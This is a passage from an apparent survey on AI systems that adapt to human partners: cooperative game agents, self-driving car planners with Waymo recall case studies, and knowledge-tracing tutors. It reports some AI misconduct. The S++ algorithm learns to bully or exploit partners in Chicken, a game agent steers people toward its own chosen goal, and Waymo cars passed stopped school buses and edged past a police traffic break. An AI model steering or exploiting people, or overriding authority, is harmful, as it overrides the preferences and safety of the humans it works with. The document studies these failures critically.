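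In a harder version with six salads, each partner could make only two, and an agent that simply led might choose a salad its partner couldn't make. The Level 2 agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for the other designs, which had no nested training for this version. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 language model succeeded in 89% of episodes when every partner could make every salad, but only 33% in this version. The program's success rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth.

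Biswas and colleagues attribute the result to probing. The agent picks up an ingredient and holds it, and partners who can use it react after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who can't. But the agent's first ingredient was usable in 87% of episodes. When it wasn't, the agent switched 61% of the time, and only 21% of the episodes with a switch succeeded. Switching therefore led to success in about 2% of all episodes. Most successes came from a good first choice, perhaps based on memory of earlier episodes with the same partner.

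Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE. They delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, a significant difference. The rate rose over the five episodes with NestRL and stayed roughly flat with PACE. Biswas and colleagues interpret the rise as the agent adapting to the person, but people learning to follow an agent that leads would produce the same pattern. The comparison also used PACE with its original training, so it does not separate the effect of nested training from the effect of the network.

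### Guarantees and their assumptions

An agent trained on one kind of adaptive partner may fail with another, so it helps to know what any learner can achieve. In *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) study a person whose behaviour drifts over T episodes of a shared task. They add up the changes in the person's action probabilities in a given situation from one episode to the next, and define drift as the largest total. If a driver's chance of easing off falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the chance of holding rises by the same amount, the drift is 0.2.

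They assume that the drift per episode is at most of the order T^(-α), for some α above zero. This α has nothing to do with the one in fixed share. With α = 1, for example, the person's total change over all T episodes stays limited, however long the task lasts. The AI's regret is then at most of the order

T^max(1 - 3α/7, 1/4)

Regret here means the reward lost compared with the best single policy the AI could have kept throughout, given what the person actually did, which differs from the meaning used for the merge. With α = 1, this regret grows like T^(4/7), so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

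The AI achieves this by learning only from recent episodes, for the same reason that the merging car forgets. The simplest version restarts learning at regular intervals, which can make the AI's behaviour change abruptly. Radanovic and colleagues therefore average the policies computed from recent windows of many lengths, so that the AI's policy also changes gradually.

The assumptions are demanding, because the AI must know the rules and rewards of the task and, after every episode, observe the person's whole policy, including what they would have done in situations that never arose. If the drift does not shrink as T grows, and the person can fully influence what happens next, Radanovic and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm is likely to achieve the same kind of result. Such an algorithm would also solve a problem in learning from noisy data that computer scientists widely believe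 to be intractable.

A definition of regret that takes the person's behaviour as given misses losses that the AI causes by changing that behaviour. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with two players, Alice and Bob. Each round, Alice chooses between two options and earns 2 points if Bob chooses the same one. One type of Bob plays the first option, but if Alice plays the second even once, he switches permanently to a safe third option that gives her 1 point whatever she does. Another type does the same with the first two options reversed.

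Alice cannot find out which Bob she has without risking a permanent loss. Her best plan is to pick an option at random and stay with it, which earns 1.5 points on average. If she picks wrongly, she has almost no regret by Radanovic and colleagues' measure, since both options now give 1 point. But she earns half of what she would have earned by starting with the other option, a loss that Loftin and Oliehoek call adaptive regret.

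Bob might be more forgiving. They call a partner open-ended if Alice always reaches the same long-run average by committing to an option, whatever she did before. This still isn't enough. Their theorem covers games with N options in which the players score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For N of at least 3, and for any learning algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob with whom her adaptive regret per round is at least

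½ · ((N - 2)/N - δ)²

where δ can be as small as one likes. In the game with ten levers, that is about 0.32 points a round.

The proof works because Bob can keep lengthening the time that Alice must stay with one option before he settles down. If she moves on too early, she never learns how good that option would have been, but she may also spend a long time waiting on the wrong one. Ordinary learners can also respond slowly after a long history. If Alice has spent 1,000 rounds on one option and then switches, a Bob who responds to how often she has made each choice will need more than 1,000 more rounds to change his response.

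Known algorithms succeed if Bob always settles within a fixed time, regardless of history. The theorem also assumes an infinite game and allows Bob's strategy to be chosen to defeat Alice's algorithm, and few human partners behave like that. A learner that works with people may therefore still be possible, even though none can cooperate well with every adaptive partner. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally towards the shared goal. NestRL makes a narrower assumption of this kind, that partners reason one level below the AI.

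### Learning to cooperate with people over repeated rounds

People may be easier partners than the worst case if the AI can tell them what it intends. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could build cooperation in repeated games where the players' interests partly conflict. They compared 25 algorithms on six measures in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Only S++ was among the best on every measure at every game length.

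S++ chooses among a set of simple strategies, some fair and some aggressive. It keeps an aspiration level, which is a target for its average payoff, and considers only strategies that could reach that target. It follows one for a few rounds, adjusts the aspiration level based on what it earned, and chooses again. S++ usually began cooperating with a copy of itself within relatively few rounds, while many learning programs need thousands, if they ever cooperate.

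S++ did not reliably establish cooperation with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and its human partners both cooperated in under 30% of rounds, though people did no better with one another. Crandall and colleagues then made a new version, S#, which lets the players send messages from a fixed list before each round, for instance to propose a plan or make a threat. S# bases its messages on the strategy it is following and favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.

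In the final study, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was a person or the program S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people played each other or S#. They also helped pairs start cooperating sooner. Many participants could not tell S# from a person.

Pairs of S# programs did better still, which the preprint *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) attributes to their loyalty and honesty. S# usually kept cooperating once cooperation had begun, and usually did what it had announced. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well if they had been as loyal and honest as S#.

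This is good evidence that simple messages help when partners meet for dozens of rounds. In a merge, a driver usually meets the other car only once, so they can't learn whether its signals are honest and must rely on what such signals usually mean.

### Whether adaptation makes an AI harder to predict

An AI that keeps adjusting has fewer stable habits for its partner to learn than one that never changes. When both adapt at once, their adjustments can also cancel out. For example, if two people block each other on a narrow path and both switch sides, they will block each other again, and this will continue until one of them stops adapting.

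NestRL provides some evidence that an agent should sometimes hold firm. With partners who wait, the agents trained only on Level 0 programs chose first in just 23% to 46% of episodes, which led to deadlocks. The Level 2 agent usually chose first and kept to its choice. People did well with it, but the study did not compare it with an otherwise identical agent that followed its partner's choice.

Holding firm suits a kitchen, where a clash spoils one salad, but not a merge.

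Signalling has the best support, because Crandall and colleagues compared the same algorithm with and without messages in games with people. Limiting how fast the AI adapts has less support. Radanovic and colleagues designed their gradual changes partly because people might react badly to sudden ones, but they proved a bound and did not test the approach on people.

The results for TALENTS are some evidence against the objection. It can change its estimate of its partner at every step, yet people trusted it significantly more than the agent trained directly with the pool. One of the trust questions was whether the teammate's actions were reliable and predictable.

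### Exploitation and steering

If an AI gives in to pressure, people may learn to pressure it. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites studies in which people who believed their partner was a machine were more likely to lie and cheat, and less inclined to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas. The participants in Crandall and colleagues' final study did not know what they were playing with, so people might cooperate less with a partner that is visibly a robot.

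In the merge, edging forward to test the driver is worthwhile only while at least 41% of drivers make room. If half do so now, but some stop once they learn that the car always backs down, the share could fall below that level. The car's own adaptation would then have left too few drivers who make room, and it would do best to wait every time.

The learning algorithm S++ can exploit its partner or be exploited, depending on the partner. Crandall and colleagues tested it in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. Against a program called Bully, S++ learned to give in because resisting earned it a lower payoff. It taught a weaker learning program to accept being bullied. With a copy of itself, it first tried bullying, then played fairly when that failed. An algorithm that maximises its own payoff will therefore treat partners fairly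 only if treating them unfairly doesn't earn it more.

Steering can also happen when the AI and its partner share a goal. When the Level 2 agent led, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's chosen salad 84% of the time. This is harmless if all the salads are equally good, as they were in the game's scoring, but a person who prefers another salad has less influence over which one gets made. People reported less frustration with NestRL than with PACE, but neither the ratings nor the success rate measures whether they made the salad they wanted.

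Signalling and holding firm do not solve this problem, because both also make an AI better at leading its partner. One limit would be to let the AI lead only when choosing between outcomes that its partner values equally, but the AI would first have to know the partner's preferences. None of these experiments tested such a limit.

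## Self-driving cars among human road users

A self-driving car influences other road users and gives way to them. It can make a driver slow down by pulling in front, and it has to stop when a police officer holds up a hand. The people around it differ in at least four ways that affect what it should do.

| What differs | Example | How the car can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to yield | A driver opens a gap or closes it | His speed after the car signals |
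| Attention | A driver is looking at his phone | Whether he reacts to the car at all |
| Local habits | A flash of headlights means "go ahead" in one town and "keep out" in another | Experience of the place |
| Authority | An officer directs traffic, or a school bus puts out its stop arm | Uniforms, lights, signs and gestures |

In the merge, type Y drivers are willing to yield and type N drivers are not. Attention also matters, because a driver who hasn't seen the car won't make room for it, even if he would be willing to.

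Local practices can puzzle people too. In a Californian "traffic break", police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back while someone clears the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that he didn't know what this was when he first saw it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because an officer swerving with his lights on probably didn't want to be passed.

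Authority differs from the other three because it changes what the car is allowed to do. The car usually estimates what another driver wants and looks for a move that suits them both. When an officer gives an order, the car has to work out whether this person is entitled to give it, whether it is meant for the car, and whether it still applies.

### Tracking, prediction and planning

Traditional self-driving car software runs a loop many times a second. Tracking uses sensor data to estimate where every road user is and how fast each is moving. Prediction extends those tracks a few seconds into the future, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning then picks a path for the car that stays clear of the predicted ones.

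Software that finishes its predictions before it starts to plan treats the other driver's path as fixed. In the merge, the driver slows down because the car signals, and a forecast made without the signal omits this reaction. Suppose that either type of driver eases off with probability 0.2 when nobody is signalling, and that the software uses this figure whatever the car does. It then predicts the same behaviour from Y and N, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief at 0.5 however the driver reacts, and the car waits. The car also has no reason to edge forward, although doing so earned 1.25 points per merge for a car that took the reaction into account.

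Running the loop repeatedly reduces the problem. If a driver leaves a wide gap, the tracker detects it and the car can take it. But the car misses gaps that drivers open only when someone signals that they want one. In dense traffic, every path may look blocked, so the car stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

A planner can also rely too much on other people's reactions. If it assumed that every driver would brake for the merging car, the car would always merge, even in front of a type N driver.

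### Planning through a driver's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a planner that takes the reaction into account in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). For each series of moves u_R that the car might make from situation x, the planner first works out the driver's answer:

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here u_H is the driver's action and R_H is the driver's reward, which the researchers estimated from recorded driving using inverse reinforcement learning. The car chooses the action u_R that maximises its own reward, R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)). It plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again.

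The planner influenced drivers in ways that nobody had programmed. When the researchers rewarded the car for slowing a driver down, it moved in front of the driver and braked. When they rewarded it for letting a driver cross a junction first, it backed up slightly at the stop line, which showed that it was yielding. Ten people then drove alongside the car in a simulator, and they mostly reacted as the planner had predicted.

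This is early evidence that a car can take its effect on people into account when it plans, but the model of the driver is idealised. It assumes that the driver knows the car's next few moves and responds to them in the best way, which a driver on the phone does not do. It also uses the same reward for every driver. The method gives the car no reason to be considerate in how it influences people, so the car will push a driver out of his lane if its reward favours that.

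In a companion paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh and colleagues let the driver's type vary and had the car probe it. They added a bonus to the car's reward:

λ · [H(b) - H(b′)]

H measures how uncertain a belief is, b and b′ are the beliefs before and after the driver reacts, and λ sets the weight given to information. With two driver types, H is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the type is certain.

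In the merge, edging forward removes 0.62 bits of uncertainty on average, and watching removes 0.19. Edging loses 1 point, so the bonus makes edging more attractive than watching if λ is above about 2.3 points per bit. Like PACE's reward for identifying a partner, the bonus is given even for information that the car can't use, such as a single observation from watching.

Eight people took part in the experiment, again in a simulator. They drove either attentively or while playing a game on a phone, and the self-driving car had to infer which. It could nudge towards the driver's lane, brake in front of them, or nudge into a junction. An attentive driver tends to react to such a move, while a distracted one carries on. The car that made these moves assigned a significantly higher probability to the driver's true state than a car that only watched.

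The sample was small and nobody could get hurt, so people may have reacted more calmly than they would on a road. The test is also riskiest with the inattentive drivers it is meant to find. A car that nudges towards one of them must be able to get back into its own lane without that driver's help.

### Estimating how selfish a driver is

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) took a measure from social psychology for *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*. Social value orientation is an angle φ that describes how a person weighs his own reward against someone else's:

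utility = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other's reward)

A driver with φ = 0 cares only about his own reward. At 45 degrees he gives equal weight to his own reward and the other person's, and at 90 degrees he cares only about the other person's. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss.

Suppose the driver loses 2 points by making room for the merging car, and the car gains its usual 10. He makes room if 10 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which is true for any angle above about 11 degrees. If the car would gain only 1 point, because there is plenty of space behind him, the angle has to exceed 63 degrees. The same driver may therefore be type Y towards a car that is running out of lane and type N towards one that could easily merge behind him. The car can predict how he will act in both situations from his angle, but not from a fixed label.

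Schwarting and colleagues' car observes how a driver moves and estimates the angle that best explains those movements. It then predicts both cars' paths by finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither car would do better by changing only its own plan. They tested the method on simulated merges and left turns, and on recordings of American highway traffic. Estimating the angle reduced the error in predicted paths by 25%.

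Predicting recorded traffic better doesn't show that a car would merge better, because the recorded drivers were reacting to people and not to the car. A car that relies on the angle, or on another estimate of what a driver wants, can also mistake inattention for selfishness. With Sadigh and colleagues' probe, a car can make the opposite mistake, because a selfish driver may see the nudge and ignore it.

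### What is known about deployed cars

The best evidence about self-driving cars that carry passengers comes from what their makers publish and the incidents they must report to regulators. Most of it concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a large model that predicts what other road users will do and also generates paths for the car. Combining the two tasks lets the predictions depend on the car's own moves, but doesn't guarantee that they do. The policy that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained by self-play in 2025 doesn't need a separate prediction step, because it learned from simulated cars that reacted to it.

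According to the filings, Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do and have built-in features to keep them out of the way of vehicles with priority, such as buses. People can also advise a car remotely. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, it sent the company *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA asked what part the remote assistants played in deciding whether a car could go, and requested video showing the car's planned path beside the predicted paths of other road users.

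One of Waymo's earlier recalls concerned cars that could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company usually fixes with a software update while the cars stay on the road.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, contains Waymo's explanation.

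While the car was yielding to the bus, its software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then moved off to clear the path. Earlier software also had features to keep cars out of the way, but they had not caused this behaviour. It first appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo installed that release on most of its cars in mid-September. The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on.

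Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and traced the cause in October. The company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour. After the update, the cars no longer prioritised keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing.

One can reasonably infer from the filing that the cars misread what another driver wanted. If so, they were adapting to a mistaken idea of their partner, and a feature meant as a courtesy led them to drive past a school bus that was letting children on or off. The filing does not specify which movements or signals misled the software, or whether the other vehicle was usually the school bus itself.

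The explanation may also be incomplete. NHTSA had opened its investigation after a media report that a Waymo came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* says this happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, and adds that the Austin school district reported 19 other incidents.

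On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The update may still have helped, because the period after it was almost a year long and the period before it only about two months. But cars kept passing school buses, so either the new priority didn't always take effect or some of the cars were passing buses for a different reason.

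### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where someone directs traffic by hand (26E087). According to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the second recall followed a collision in which the car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from it.

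The fullest account of that filing is second-hand, in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of him. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA probably describes the same event, though the day is blacked out and only the month, May 2026, can be read. According to the copy at Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo in Austin stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, moved off after the crossing traffic had cleared, and was in a collision with a passenger car. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and lists damage but no injuries.

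News reports differ on how many vehicles the recall covers. AutoSpies and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) both give 4,488, across the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, from The Machine Record, says another report gave 3,871. The figure of 4,488 is more credible, because 3,871 is the number in an earlier recall from June 2026, which covered only fifth-generation cars, and whoever reported it may have picked up the wrong filing.

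Between mid-September and 6 November, Waymo rolled out an update meant to make its cars respond better to hand signals. The known facts are consistent with a car that stopped taking the officer's order into account once it could no longer see him, but they don't establish how the software represented the order or whether it stored it at all.

The forgetting rule that helped the merging car keep up with a changeable driver can produce this kind of mistake. Suppose a car is certain that an officer has told it to stop, and allows a 5% chance at each observation that his order has changed. After ten observations with the officer out of sight, its belief that it may go has risen from 0 to 0.33. The car then sees an empty junction. If an empty junction is 4.5 times as likely when the officer has released the car as when he hasn't, this observation raises the belief to 0.68. A second look a moment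 later, wrongly counted as independent evidence, raises it to 0.91, which is above the 0.9 threshold used for merging, even though the officer is still signalling the car to stop.

A car can reasonably forget what it has inferred about a driver, because the driver's mood may change without any sign. But an officer's order to stop normally stands until the officer or a colleague cancels it, so a car that loses sight of the officer has reason to keep waiting. A car that follows this rule will sometimes wait at an empty junction after the officer has left, and a remote assistant may have to tell it to move.

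### The traffic break and the freeway ban

On 6 November 2026, the day Waymo finished that update, one of its cars met a traffic break on Interstate 280, just south of San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) was holding traffic back so that someone could clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the car edges towards an opening near the police cars and hesitates. Officers then move their cars to block it, one of them swerving into the gap, and the Waymo returns to the queue. Rivers adds that it drove briefly on the shoulder.

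CHP described what the car did, but not why. The software may have failed to recognise the police cars. It may have recognised them but treated them like a patrol car parked at an accident, which drivers normally pass with care. Or it may have classified them as holding back other people but not the car. Each error would need a different repair, and the video doesn't show which one occurred.

The car responded to its partners by giving up when they closed the gap. Probing for a gap can make sense in a merge, but it was wrong from the start with the police, who had already used their lights and position to tell drivers to stay behind. Hogan understood this without knowing the local custom.

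Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars in the state, barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on freeways. The DMV's main finding, quoted by the Associated Press in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Three Waymos had driven into one on 5 November. Several reports present the ban as a consequence of the traffic break, but the DMV listed that as a separate incident.

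According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo cannot return to the state's freeways until it shows that its cars can deal safely with emergency vehicles and construction zones. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in other states but continued on ordinary streets.

The construction-zone entries are largely a different kind of failure. In the June filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed them to cars that didn't recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Reading cones and closure signs correctly doesn't require estimating what anybody wants, so the ban is weak evidence about how well Waymo's cars understand people, and the traffic break is only a single case.

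### Fixed rules or learned adaptation

Engineers can handle such encounters with explicit rules, such as "stay stopped while the bus's lights are flashing", or they can train the car to work out what people want and respond to it. The case for a rule is strong for school buses because the lights and stop arm are designed to be seen, the law is clear, and the bus driver's intentions don't change what the car must do.

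The calculation used for the merge supports the same conclusion. If driving past a school bus risks a loss of 10,000 points for a gain of 10, the car has to be more than 99.9% sure that it is safe to go, compared with 90% in the merge. Predictions of other people's intentions will seldom be that reliable, and the car loses very little by waiting.

A rule also works the first time the car encounters a situation, and a regulator can check the rule. Learning how to respond to officers is harder, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain few officers and even fewer traffic breaks. A car trained by self-play will not learn what an officer's wave means unless someone builds officers into the simulator.

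The Waymo cases don't support relying on rules alone. In the school-bus failure, a faulty prediction made the car apply a sensible rule, to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, at the wrong moment. Waymo responded by ranking one rule above another, but the violations continued. At the hand-directed junction, "obey the officer" didn't help without another rule for when the officer disappears. Hogan raises similar questions, such as what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. He sees driving as social behaviour as well as rule-following, and thinks companies will have to solve these cases as they come up.

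Officials can avoid some of the difficulty of directing self-driving cars by contacting the manufacturers. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces new rules. Sierra Daily News reports that they let local emergency officials declare a temporary "do not enter" zone and send it to the manufacturers. Self-driving cars must then stay out of the zone, or leave if they are already inside. This should work well for a fire or flood that closes several streets for hours, because no car has to interpret a gesture.

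Drawing a zone on a map would help less with a traffic break, which moves along the road and may be over in minutes. The officers on Interstate 280 improvised their blockade, and the California Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the event. An officer in the middle of a junction is also unlikely to stop to draw a zone.

Rules should set what the car may do around people with authority, and the car should adapt to individual drivers within those limits. Learning would still help it recognise an officer or read a gesture, but the car should never disobey an order to stop because of a guess about what someone wants. When it is unsure whether an order applies, it should wait and ask a remote assistant. A car that waits while an officer is waving it on will hold up everyone behind it, but that delay is usually much easier to put right than a collision.

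### When robotaxis meet each other

Very little is known about how self-driving cars from different companies behave towards one another. The Austin video of three robotaxis blocking one another is only an anecdote, so it can't show how often this happens. NHTSA's crash reports would not show this either, because a standoff without contact doesn't count as a crash.

Cars from the same company can get stuck too. Potter mentions a passenger who reported spending 50 minutes behind a cluster of Waymos. The cause is unclear, but identical software doesn't by itself prevent a standoff. If two identical cars both follow the rule "wait until the other one goes", neither will go. The same thing happens if two companies independently write cautious rules like this one.

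The cars can break the tie by moving at random, without any agreement between the companies. Suppose that each car creeps forward with probability 0.1 at any moment and otherwise waits. Exactly one car moves 18% of the time and both move 1% of the time, so in about 95% of standoffs only one car moves first. The other must then detect the movement and wait. This works only if both cars treat creeping forward as a claim to go first, and the Waymo and the Zoox in the Austin video did not resolve their standoff this way.

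## Tutoring systems and students who differ

A tutoring program can set a student dozens of exercises on one skill, but each answer is weak evidence, because students who know the skill sometimes slip and students who don't sometimes guess right. The student's knowledge also changes during the lesson.

### Knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing uses a student's answers to estimate the probability that she has learned a skill. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, gave the method its standard form. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* describes an early use in a program that taught coding through several hundred rules. The program estimated the probability that the student had learned each rule, and revised the estimate whenever she had an opportunity to use that rule.

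The method needs four numbers for each skill. The values below are for the student who is learning to add fractions.

| Number | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | She knows the skill before the first exercise | 0.30 |
| Slip (s) | She answers wrongly although she knows the skill | 0.10 |
| Guess (g) | She answers correctly although she doesn't know it | 0.20 |
| Learning rate (t) | She learns the skill from one exercise, if she didn't know it before | 0.15 |

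For a single skill, her type is either "learned" or "not learned", and L is the program's belief that she has learned it. Bayes' rule turns L into a new value, L′, after each answer:

After a correct answer: L′ = L(1 - s) / [L(1 - s) + (1 - L)g]

After a wrong answer: L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 - L)(1 - g)]

The exercise may also have taught her the skill, so the program then makes one more adjustment:

Next L = L′ + (1 - L′)t

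If her first answer is correct, Bayes' rule raises L from 0.30 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.71. Two more correct answers raise it to 0.93 and then 0.99. If her first answer is wrong, Bayes' rule cuts L to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.56), or 0.05, and the learning step raises it to 0.19.

So a student ends up at 0.19 whether she types 4/6 for 1/2 + 1/3 or 2/5, which is what you get by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. The two mistakes mean different things, because 4/6 at least has the right denominator, but knowledge tracing only records that both are wrong.

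The learning step allows for a change of type, as forgetting did for the merging car, but only in one direction. The standard model assumes that a student never forgets, so its estimate of what she knows is the same after the summer holidays as before them. It also assumes that every exercise has some chance of teaching her, so with these numbers a long run of wrong answers still leaves L at about 0.17. A human teacher would conclude by then that more exercises weren't helping.

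Engineers can check the model by comparing its predictions with students' next answers. At L = 0.71, it predicts a correct answer with probability 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.70. If students with that estimate get far fewer than 70% of their next answers right, at least one of the model's four numbers is wrong.

### What a wrong guess rate does

Many programs treat a skill as mastered once L reaches 0.95, which takes this student three correct answers in a row. The table shows how much that number depends on the guess rate.

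| Correct answers in a row | L with a guess rate of 0.20 | L with a guess rate of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Above 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5 | Above 0.99 | 0.96 |

Suppose the exercises are true-or-false questions, which a student without the skill guesses right half the time, but the tutor still uses a guess rate of 0.20. After three correct answers, it calculates a 0.99 probability that the student has the skill and moves her on. The correct probability is 0.84, so 16 out of 100 students with that record move on without the skill.

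Setting the guess rate too high wastes time. If students type their answers and lucky guesses are rarer, a tutor set to a guess rate of 0.50 gives them two more exercises than necessary.

Some combinations of the four numbers give absurd results. A correct answer raises the estimate only if 1 - s is greater than g, so if slipping and guessing were both very common, each correct answer would lower it. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* works out the range of values in which the model behaves as intended. Software that fits the numbers to old student records can produce values outside that range, so somebody should check the fitted values.

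### Choosing the next exercise

A tutor with a mastery threshold keeps setting exercises on a skill until L reaches the threshold, then moves on. The threshold serves the same purpose as the 0.9 in the merge. A threshold of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which is about right if moving a student on too early is 19 times as bad as setting one exercise she didn't need.

A threshold determines when the tutor stops, but not whether it should explain, set an easier exercise or test the student before then. Suppose a worked explanation takes as long as two exercises and teaches the skill to 40% of the students who lack it, but gives the tutor no information. If the probability that a student knows the skill is 0.19, the explanation raises it to 0.52, while two exercises raise it to 0.42 on average. If the probability is 0.93, the explanation raises it to 0.96 and the exercises to 0.95 on average, but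 the exercises also show whether the student is ready to move on. The tutor should therefore explain to the first student and test the second.

A tutor can compare whole sequences of such choices by planning over its belief about the student, with the same partially observable model that a car can use for a driver. An exercise then gives the student practice and also gives the tutor information about the student. Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, with several assumptions about how students learn. In two concept-learning tasks, both much simpler than a school subject, people learned faster from the planned lessons than from the baseline. Brückner and Nioche (2020) partially replicated the model in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*.

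A good plan requires an accurate model of the student. If the worked explanation teaches only 20% of students, rather than the 40% the planner assumes, it takes the student at 0.19 only to 0.35. Two exercises would have done better, so a planner using the 40% figure will make the wrong choice with every such student.

Doroudi's *Where's The Reward?* reviews about fifty years of attempts to plan lessons with reinforcement learning. More than half of the studies that compared planned sequences with simpler ones found a significant advantage for planning. Planning worked best where researchers built in psychological theories of how people learn, rather than leaving the program to discover everything from data. I expect published studies to overstate the method's benefits somewhat, since null results are harder to publish.

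### Adaptive practice in ten Taipei schools

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind of planning in a real course. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and National Taiwan University worked with the Taipei city government to teach Python to high-school students for five months. All the students had the same videos and chatbot. Half of them, chosen at random, worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each problem.

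Students rarely get code right on the first try, often because of a typo, so ordinary knowledge tracing would have kept its estimate of their knowledge low however much they learned. Chung and colleagues' program instead describes each student with three numbers for her starting level, her ceiling and her speed of learning. A language model reads her code and her chats with the tutor, and estimates how many of her attempts were serious and how useful her questions were. The program uses these estimates to update the three numbers. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems, gives her the first problem from the best sequence, and plans again.

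The students took a final exam on paper without AI. Among the 770 students in the analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. A gain of 0.15 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues equate it to six to nine months of schooling, but they assume students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year, a rate that varies a lot between countries and subjects.

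Because both groups had the same tutor, this trial tests adaptation and not just access to a tutor. The results call for some caution because the analysis leaves out 154 final-year students, which the researchers had not planned in their preregistration. They had a sensible reason, since the adaptive program reached those students only about halfway through a shortened course. The two groups also lost almost the same share of students overall.

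The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, so some of the gain may come from the difficulty of the problems rather than a better fit to each student. Chung and colleagues use pilot data to argue against this, but that analysis had only 28 observations, too few to settle the question.

The adaptive group spent more time and made more attempts, though it didn't complete more problems. This extra engagement accounts statistically for nearly all of the gain. It is plausible that engagement caused the gain, but engagement wasn't randomly assigned. More of the adaptive group had also said they joined to learn skills for the AI era (44%, against 32% of the others), which may have made them try harder regardless of the order of the problems.

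### Tutors that hold a conversation

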